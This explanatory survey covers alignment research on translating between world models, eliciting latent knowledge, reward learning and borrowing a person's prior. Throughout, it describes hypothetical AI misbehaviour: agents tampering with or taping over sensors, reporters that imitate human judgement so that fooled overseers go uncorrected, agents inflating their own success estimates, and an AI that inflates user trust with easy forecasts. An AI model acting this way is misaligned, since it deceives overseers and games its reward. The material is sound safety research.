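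Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol tosses it 1,000 times and notes which side comes up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. They almost always have the same majority side, so knowing the first batch's majority side leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the second's. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines Carol's majority side to within about 0.12 bits. The utility function of a person who thought only in terms of majority sides could be carried over fairly accurately to a model that uses biases.

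Even when the average error is small, there can be large errors in particular cases. For a yes-or-no variable, 0.12 bits of uncertainty can mean that the best guess is wrong 6% of the time. In Carol's case, most of the uncertainty comes from coins with a bias close to one half. The average also applies only if coins turn up as often as both models predict. An agent that can choose its coins may pick the ones for which the translation is unreliable.

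### Do the things people value qualify?

A natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observable alone and the observables are independent given that quantity. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be estimated from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and distant portions are approximately independent given the temperature.

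Happiness is a harder case than the tank's state. For it to be a natural latent over someone's face and voice, each would have to reveal how happy the person is, and happiness would have to be the only thing linking them. But people sometimes smile when they are miserable, and tiredness affects both the face and the voice. Happiness might come closer to satisfying the conditions over larger samples of behaviour, as the tank's state did with more readings, but nobody has shown this.

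Even if happiness fails the conditions, it could still be a function of the latents in a particular AI's model. The theorem implies only that Alice can't guarantee this for every model Bob might have.

Tampering can also break the conditions. If an agent tapes over the sensor at noon, the evening readings no longer reveal whether the tank is full, so "full or empty" is no longer a natural latent over the morning and evening readings. People would need other evidence of the tank's state, such as its weight.

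*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a forum post from June 2026, mainly criticizes the lack of tests on human values. It points out that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and connect the mathematics to them rather loosely. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate is about such values. The post proposes working through a range of examples in more detail, from balls, oranges and an ideal gas to monogamy and consciousness, but the author has not yet constructed the latents.

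Commenters suggest harder cases. One doubts that "chair" is a natural latent, because rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats are alike in that one person can sit on them, which is a different kind of similarity from the one between dogs. Another proposes honesty, using the example of an ant trap. The trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, yet few people would call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because people don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. A far more capable AI might see humans the same way. A third adds that calling something dishonest usually also expresses disapproval. If so, two agents could agree on every prediction about someone's behaviour and still disagree about whether it was honest.

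Adragna, another forum commenter, objects that any dataset contains a huge number of natural latents, so it is unclear which ones an AI will learn. All dogs share whatever makes them dogs, but grey dogs with three legs share that and more, and the same is true of every other subset. Wentworth and Lorell prove that two natural latents over the same observables contain the same information, but this doesn't settle which observables to use, because they assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into $X_1$ and $X_2$. They do expect many systems to converge on natural latents, because such variables compactly summarise what one part of the world reveals about another.

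Progress on these questions may be slow, because Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the whole line of research has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

### Translators and simulators

Even when a translation exists, someone has to find it inside a trained system. The obvious way is to train the system to answer questions about its hidden states in cases where people know the answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this may fail.

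"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building with many sensors and moving parts that protects a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering in some form, but people who see only the footage can't tell that anything is wrong.

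The developers therefore add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions like whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on simple cases, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training.

A *direct translator* applies the right $\phi$ to the predictor's own inferences. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator locates the diamond in that representation and reports whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the footage. It reports $P_H(x\mid o(h))$, in the notation used for the person's own model as a scorer.

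An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers in every training case, so they have the same training loss. They differ only once the system finds a plan that would fool people, which is when an honest answer is most valuable. If the labels contain mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. An agent that plans using the simulator's answers has the same incentive to tamper with the camera as an agent that people judge directly from the footage.

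Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) look for the worst case. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a plausible situation in which it produces a bad reporter. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives an example. A human simulator ignores most of the predictor's inferences, so developers might reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answer would then depend on the internal state without revealing any of the predictor's information.

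In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. The problem is still unsolved in 2026, but *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally and proves a limit on possible solutions.

One example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements but isn't included in the reports. The developers can directly check answers about wind but not about sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on whether the sun was actually shining. An honest AI reports its own best estimate, while another might report whatever the evaluation process would accept. Both can be optimal in training and adapt perfectly when conditions change.

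Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that considers only the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show how often training would fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internal workings or that favour some capable agents over others for a reason besides their behaviour.

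Some evidence suggests that examining a system's internals could help. According to a summary in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found patterns in the models' internal activity that carry information about what is true. But where people know the answers, the truth usually matches what people would conclude, so it is hard to tell which one a pattern represents.

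*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also proposes a training method, in which developers train a model under evaluators of varying quality and indicate the quality each time. When they deploy the model, they ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will extend the trend beyond the best evaluator it has seen. The model could reasonably do this by reporting the information it has, or by giving answers that would satisfy a very attentive person with excellent cameras, whom a clever enough plan could still fool.

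### Recovering a model from what an agent does

Developers might instead infer an agent's model from its choices. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at multi-step goals, however its developers built it. The method is to give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways and observe which one it tries.

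For example, suppose a pump works 70% of the time and an agent will try to run it ten times. The agent first chooses between action $a$, which meets the goal if at most $k$ attempts succeed, and action $b$, which meets it if more than $k$ succeed. The chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and of at most seven is 0.62, so an optimal agent chooses $b$ when $k$ is six and $a$ when $k$ is seven. Anyone who sees the agent's choice change between those two values can estimate that the pump works about 70% of the time, without looking inside the agent.

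In general, let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat P$ the estimate. If the agent can handle goals with up to $n$ steps, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 when $n$ is 101 and 0.007 when $n$ is 10,001. In a test with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state.

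The method recovers the true behaviour of the environment, which may differ from what the agent believes. If the agent instead plans almost optimally according to its own beliefs, the same queries recover those beliefs. The beliefs would be more useful for translation, since $\phi$ has to start from the model the agent uses.

However, the theorem covers only environments the agent can observe completely. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an equally flexible agent would have to learn about latent variables in other environments.

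*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments with hidden states. It also covers agents that act partly at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real hidden states and an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. For the goals in the proof, moving at random after the first action is optimal. Only the first choice, between $a$ and $b$, requires the agent to know the probability that the observer is trying to recover.

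To use this method, people would already need to be able to state goals in terms of the hidden states, and the agent would need to interpret those goals as intended. That requires a translation between their terms and the agent's, which is what they were trying to find.

People could avoid this requirement by stating goals in terms of observations. But Cifuentes points out that an agent can then be optimal without knowing the underlying world, and he leaves open how much of its model could still be recovered. In the tank example, the model with level and temperature and the model with the rotated variables predict the same observations after every action. They therefore lead to the same choices for every goal stated in terms of observations, and no series of questions about such goals could reveal which model the agent uses.

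## Can people fix only part of the model and let the agent learn the rest?

If an agent's observations can't show whether its first variable is the water level or a mixture of level and temperature, people have to supply the missing information. A few fixed facts might be enough to give their words a meaning, and the agent could then learn the rest of the model.

### What data cannot teach

Everitt and colleagues noted that designers have to specify how users' data depend on an unobserved reward function. Designers also have to specify how sensor readings depend on the state of a tank that nobody ever looks inside, even if the agent can act on the tank. Suppose that in one model, opening a valve fills the tank and the sensor is right 90% of the time. Swapping "full" and "empty" gives a second model, in which opening the valve empties the tank and the sensor is wrong 90% of the time. Both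 models predict the same readings after every action, so only the agent's prior can make one more probable than the other.

Designers don't have to supply every link, though. Let $q$ be the chance that the tank is full after the agent opens the valve, and $r$ the chance that a sensor reading is right. The agent then sees "full" with probability $qr+(1-q)(1-r)$. If this is 0.9, the valve may be perfect and the sensor 90% accurate, or the other way round. If readings err independently, the agent can distinguish these cases by taking a second reading each time, because both readings show "full" with probability 0.81 in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

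But the mirror image of the first case, with $q=0$ and $r=0.1$, also gives 0.9 and 0.81. So the data can narrow $q$ and $r$ down to two possibilities, a model and its mirror image. Designers can choose between them by specifying one fact, for example that $q$ is above one half.

People can also get the link wrong. When the data are users' actions, one suggestion is to treat them as evidence of what users want, assuming that users act more or less rationally. Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, which may not resemble a rational user's actions.

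### A fixed outline with learned details

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, proposed a general way to fix what a state means while leaving the physics open. In a review of Wentworth's post on the pointers problem, she argues that because people learn, a person's model is better seen as a prior over many hypotheses than as a single picture of the world. The utility function then has to make sense under every hypothesis in the prior.

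Her solution starts with a fixed outline of the world, which has a set of coarse states $S$, a starting state, and a reward $R(s)$ for each coarse state $s$. Each hypothesis has its own, more detailed states $X$ and an interpretation map $f$ that sends every detailed state $x$ to a coarse one. The reward for $x$ is $R(f(x))$.

The map also has to respect how the world changes. Suppose the outline gives an exact probability $T(s',o\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ and observation $o$. A hypothesis with probabilities $T'$ would then have to satisfy

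$$\sum_{x':\,f(x')=s'}T'(x',o\mid x,a)=T(s',o\mid f(x),a)$$

The left side adds up the chances of all the detailed states that count as $s'$, and the total must match the outline.

Requiring every hypothesis to reproduce the outline's exact probabilities is too strict, because the hypotheses would then all predict the same observations equally well and the agent would have nothing to learn. Kosoy's outline therefore gives a set of permitted probability distributions for each state and action. A hypothesis made of ordinary probabilities is acceptable if the totals on the left always form a distribution in that set.

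For example, suppose the outline has only the states "full" and "empty". It says that the pump fills an empty tank at least 80% of the time, that a full tank stays full, and that the sensor is right at least 80% of the time. Two hypotheses fit:

- The first describes the water in litres, and its map sends any state with at least 90 litres to "full". The pump always works, but condensation makes a fifth of the sensor's readings wrong.
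- The second describes the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and its map sends any state above a certain pressure to "full". The sensor is always right, but air in the pipe stops the pump a fifth of the time.

The agent gives the two hypotheses equal odds, runs the pump on an empty tank and gets a sensor reading of "empty". This reading had a probability of 0.2 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. The tank is full if the first hypothesis is right and empty if the second is, so the probability of a full tank is 0.5. The agent then reads the sensor again. If it shows "full", the first hypothesis must be right and the tank is full. If it shows "empty", the odds shift to 5 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, and the probability of a full tank drops to 1/6.

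The two hypotheses describe the pump and the sensor differently and have no variables in common. The agent can still average their results, because both maps lead to the same two coarse states. The mirror-image hypothesis, in which the pump empties the tank and the sensor is usually wrong, doesn't fit the outline.

Hypotheses can also contain sets of distributions. Kosoy calls an agent that uses such hypotheses infra-Bayesian. It judges an action by its worst expected result over the set. Suppose that, under a hypothesis, we know only that the pump works between 80% and 100% of the time, and that running it reduces utility by 0.35. The agent values pumping at 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, so it would prefer another plan worth 0.5. An agent that assumed the midpoint of 90% would value pumping at 0.55 and run the pump.

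If all the hypotheses are ordinary ones, the agent plans and scores with a single prior, so it expects to gain nothing by taping over the sensor. The danger is that the agent can't learn about anything the outline rules out. Under an outline where the sensor is right at least 80% of the time after every action, the agent can never learn about tape. If a prankster tapes the sensor, the agent settles on the least wrong of its hypotheses, as misspecified models do. The designers could let the sensor have any accuracy after an action called "tape", but only if they thought of tape first. If they loosened every link this way to be safe, the mirror image would fit again, and the agent couldn't tell full from empty.

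The outline also has to contain the right kinds of thing. If it has a state with happy ghosts and a state with unhappy ghosts, but none without ghosts, every hypothesis has to sort its states into those two, however good its physics is. Designers who discovered such a mistake would want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns about its goal in a way it can't influence, but plans as if nobody will ever change the learning process. Such an agent would have no reason to resist a change to that process.

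Machine learning researchers have tried a more modest version, in which people fix the structure of a task but the agent is unsure when the terms that describe it apply. *Reward Machines for Deep RL* (2024) describes tasks in a formal language built from named properties of the environment, and the agent has only a noisy idea of when each property holds. The paper identifies pitfalls in naive approaches and develops algorithms that use the task's structure despite the noise.

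A naive approach could let the agent steer its own estimate of success. Suppose a detector gives a 30% chance that a tank is full, and the task is complete once the tank has been full at least once. A program that treats five looks at the same unchanged tank as independent chances would calculate the probability of success as $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. The agent could keep raising this estimate by looking at the tank again, without doing anything to fill it.

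### Rewards that an experiment can reveal

Kosoy's review leaves open what an agent can be sure of learning when no observation distinguishes two of its hypotheses. Her earlier paper *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) begins with a case of this problem in which learning is impossible.

The problem is like a sealed tank with two levers and no sensor. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, and then 1 when the tank is full and 0 when it is empty. Under one hypothesis, the left lever fills the tank and the right one empties it; under the other, they do the reverse. If the weight on rewards falls by 10% each step, an agent that knew which lever fills the tank would collect 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 in total. An agent that considers the two hypotheses equally likely expects 5 whatever it does.

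The gap of 4.5 is the agent's *Bayesian regret*, the average amount by which it falls short of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. The gap disappears under the score $u_M(h)$, which replaces the true reward with the agent's own expected reward. Every policy then scores 5, so the score doesn't show how much the agent loses by not knowing the environment. Kosoy shows that this replacement always preserves expected utility but does not always preserve regret.

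She attributes the problem to giving different rewards to states that differ in no observable way, which is like caring whether a Flying Spaghetti Monster exists when the world behaves the same either way. She proposes attaching rewards to *instrumental states* instead. An instrumental state specifies how likely each sequence of observations is under every policy the agent might follow. States in two different models are the same instrumental state if they give the same probabilities, so a reward function over instrumental states applies in every ontology without translation.

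The reward function has to be continuous, and it has to respect averages. If a state is indistinguishable from a coin toss between two others, its reward must be halfway between theirs. Kosoy proves that this is equivalent to the existence of an experiment, certain to end, whose results give an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment it began. In symbols, there is a policy $\pi$ that eventually stops and a bounded function $r$ such that

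$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu\pi}[r(h)]$$

where $\mu$ is the instrumental state and $h$ the history of the experiment.

For a tank with a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the experiment can be a single reading. Let $r$ be 1.125 if the reading is "full" and −0.125 if it is "empty". The average of $r$ is then 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 for a full tank and 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0 for an empty one.

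Now suppose the agent tapes a picture of a full tank over the sensor. The reading is always "full", so the reward is 1.125, which is more than the agent gets for a full tank without tape. The agent would tape the sensor even if its beliefs were perfectly accurate, because this reward function assigns a higher reward to taping. A better experiment would remove any tape before taking the reading. That works because a taped tank and a full tank differ in something the agent could observe, but the designers again have to think of adding this step.

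Experiments can also spoil what they measure. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the machinery jerk and wrecks the paperclips. The agent has to learn from an occasional look and then work with the shutter closed.

Her guarantee covers agents that observe the state but don't know what it means. An example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know which metal is heavier until it runs a test. The learning algorithm draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs a reward experiment, and repeats. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the regret per step is at most a constant times

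$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t)(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here $t$ is the longest average time an experiment takes, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are. The number $\tau$ measures how much the starting state matters in the long run. It has to be finite, which rules out mistakes the agent can never undo.

The regret per step goes to zero, but slowly. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the agent look about a hundred times further ahead and shrinks the bound by a factor of about 3.7. When the agent can see its rewards, the corresponding bound has a square root and shrinks by a factor of about 7. Kosoy left the proof for agents with hidden states to later work.

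More recent research on *monitored* decision processes studies similar agents in settings that are easy to simulate. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops the usual assumption that an agent always observes its reward. A common way to make agents explore is optimism, which means assuming that an unfamiliar action is very good until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) points out that this can fail when rewards are invisible. Nothing corrects the agent's high estimate, so it may repeat the action forever without looking for a way to check. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) continues this work with agents that explore using a learned model. Kosoy's algorithm avoids the problem by running its experiments on a schedule.

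Her approach excludes some values. For example, once Wentworth's spacecraft has left, there may be no experiment that can show whether the plaque is aboard. Kosoy allows a wider class of reward functions that also depend on past observations, so an agent that watched the launch could still value what it saw. But this class can make any policy optimal, just as observation-utility functions can.

Death causes a similar difficulty. If the agent always receives the same special signal once it is dead, every death gets the same reward, so a bodyguard robot couldn't prefer dying to save its client over dying for nothing.

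Work on predictive state representations, a related kind of model, suggests that the loss does occur. These models describe a state entirely by predictions about future observations. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that they can express only some of the reward functions that finite models with hidden states can. The paper also calls designing rewards without reference to a hidden state "extremely unintuitive".

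People might therefore prefer to specify a reward in a familiar model and extend it automatically to all instrumental states. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests choosing the extension whose experiment has the shortest program, but leaves the details open. Kosoy also doubts that de Blanc's translation between models would preserve averages, as her definition requires.

### Borrowing the person's prior

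Demski would have people supply their own prior along with their utility function. He argues in *Policy Alignment* that a person wants a helper to do whatever looks best by the person's own lights. Let $P_H$ be the person's prior and $U_H$ their utility function. If the AI has evidence $e$, it should choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_H}\left[U_H\mid\text{the AI does } a \text{ when it has evidence } e\right]$$

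An ordinary value learner keeps $U_H$ but uses its own probabilities.

One reason to keep a person's utilities and beliefs together is that their choices may not reveal the two separately. An agent that gives an event a low probability can behave exactly like one that cares little about what happens if the event occurs. Suppose someone won't give up 5 units of utility to prevent a leak. They might think the leak has a 1% chance of happening and would do 100 units of harm, or a 10% chance and would do 10 units. The expected harm is 1 unit either way. Now suppose an AI is sure the chance is 10%. If it uses only the person's utilities, it would prevent the leak under the first interpretation, where it expects 10 units of harm, but not under the second. If it also uses the person's beliefs, it wouldn't prevent the leak under either.

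The other reason is trust. Suppose the AI expects a plan to turn out very well, people expect it to turn out badly, and there is no time to test who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, but an AI that uses the people's prior does not. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Demski gives the example of an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese. Its plans deserve no trust even if it has learned the person's utility function perfectly.

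If the person has reason to trust the AI's model, Demski argues, nothing is lost, because the person's prior would adopt that model's conclusions. Suppose the model gives a tank a 0.95 chance of being full, and the person would otherwise give it 0.5. If they think the model is 80% likely to be reliable, and its estimate is uninformative otherwise, their probability should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. If filling the tank is worth 0.8, they would want the AI to leave it alone. If they think the model is only 60% likely to be reliable, their probability should be 0.77, and they would want the AI to fill the tank.

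A commenter on *Policy Alignment* objects that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner, unaware of this, would rather it didn't. Demski replies that an owner who considers the AI well calibrated about lotteries will approve of a policy of buying tickets in such cases, while one who doesn't has no reason to want the ticket bought. So an AI that is right but can't show it will sometimes do nothing while its owner loses out.

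The more common objection is that human beliefs are too poor to plan with, and Demski reports a good deal of alarm at the idea. He answers in part that a prior is a way of learning, so it can be much better than a person's present opinions. He concedes that people's actual probabilities are probably incoherent. He wants the AI to use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which nobody can simply copy from their behaviour or their brains.

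*Learning Normativity* compares this to learning a language. Nobody can define correct English by what people write, because people make mistakes, or by the known rules, because the rules have exceptions. Yet children learn it, and some end up writing better than their teachers. The comparison makes the goal plausible but doesn't give developers a training signal. According to the essay, any function they use to train a system towards the endorsed prior may be wrong, and so may any function for learning that function. *Learning Normativity* therefore looks for systems that can accept correction at every level.

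*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* has a model imitate human judgements of how plausible a piece of background information is and how likely an answer is given that information. In its example, the information describes dog breeds and the question is whether a photo shows a husky. A search can then look for information that people find plausible and that explains the known answers. According to the proposal, a model may not be capable enough to learn these judgements. It seems just as likely that an intensive search would find false text that persuades people.

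*Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* proposes building a prior from the AI user's beliefs about logical and empirical facts. The prior should be fairly but not completely coherent, since a completely coherent one would already assign certainty to every true statement.

If Wentworth is right that a general method of translating between models would rarely fail, an AI could use its own, better model in most cases. That would address the worry about missing variables but not the worry about trust, because an AI that believes the moon is made of blue cheese can still translate "moon" perfectly.

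### Doing better with the same prior

Kosoy agrees with Demski that the AI should use the user's prior. But to infer someone's prior and utility function from behaviour, the AI has to assume that the person acts nearly as well as that prior allows, and Kosoy finds it puzzling how an AI with the same prior could then do any better.

Kosoy answers that the AI has different ways to observe and act than the person does. If a sensor is right 90% of the time, a person who sees one "full" reading gives a full tank a probability of 0.9. An AI with the same prior that sees three independent "full" readings gives it 0.999. People also expect an advanced AI to think better, and Kosoy proposes to cover this by treating a programmable computer as one more device that an agent can use. The output of a long calculation is then an observation, and greater computing power is a special case of better access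 to the world.

The AI still needs its own beliefs to estimate $P_H$ and $U_H$. Demski thinks using them this way is less dangerous than planning with them, because an AI that knows people would strongly disagree with a plan won't carry it out. But the estimate has to come from what people do and say, and the AI can influence both. Suppose it scores outcomes using the trust people end up having in its model. If their trust is 60%, its best option is to fill the tank, which scores 0.8. If it first raises their trust to 80% with a run of easy forecasts, it can leave the tank alone and score 0.86.

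An AI that kept to the original prior would gain nothing by picking easy forecasts, because it would also condition on having picked them for being easy. For this to work, the prior has to specify what an AI's choice of forecasts implies about its reliability, and few people have ever had to form an opinion on that.
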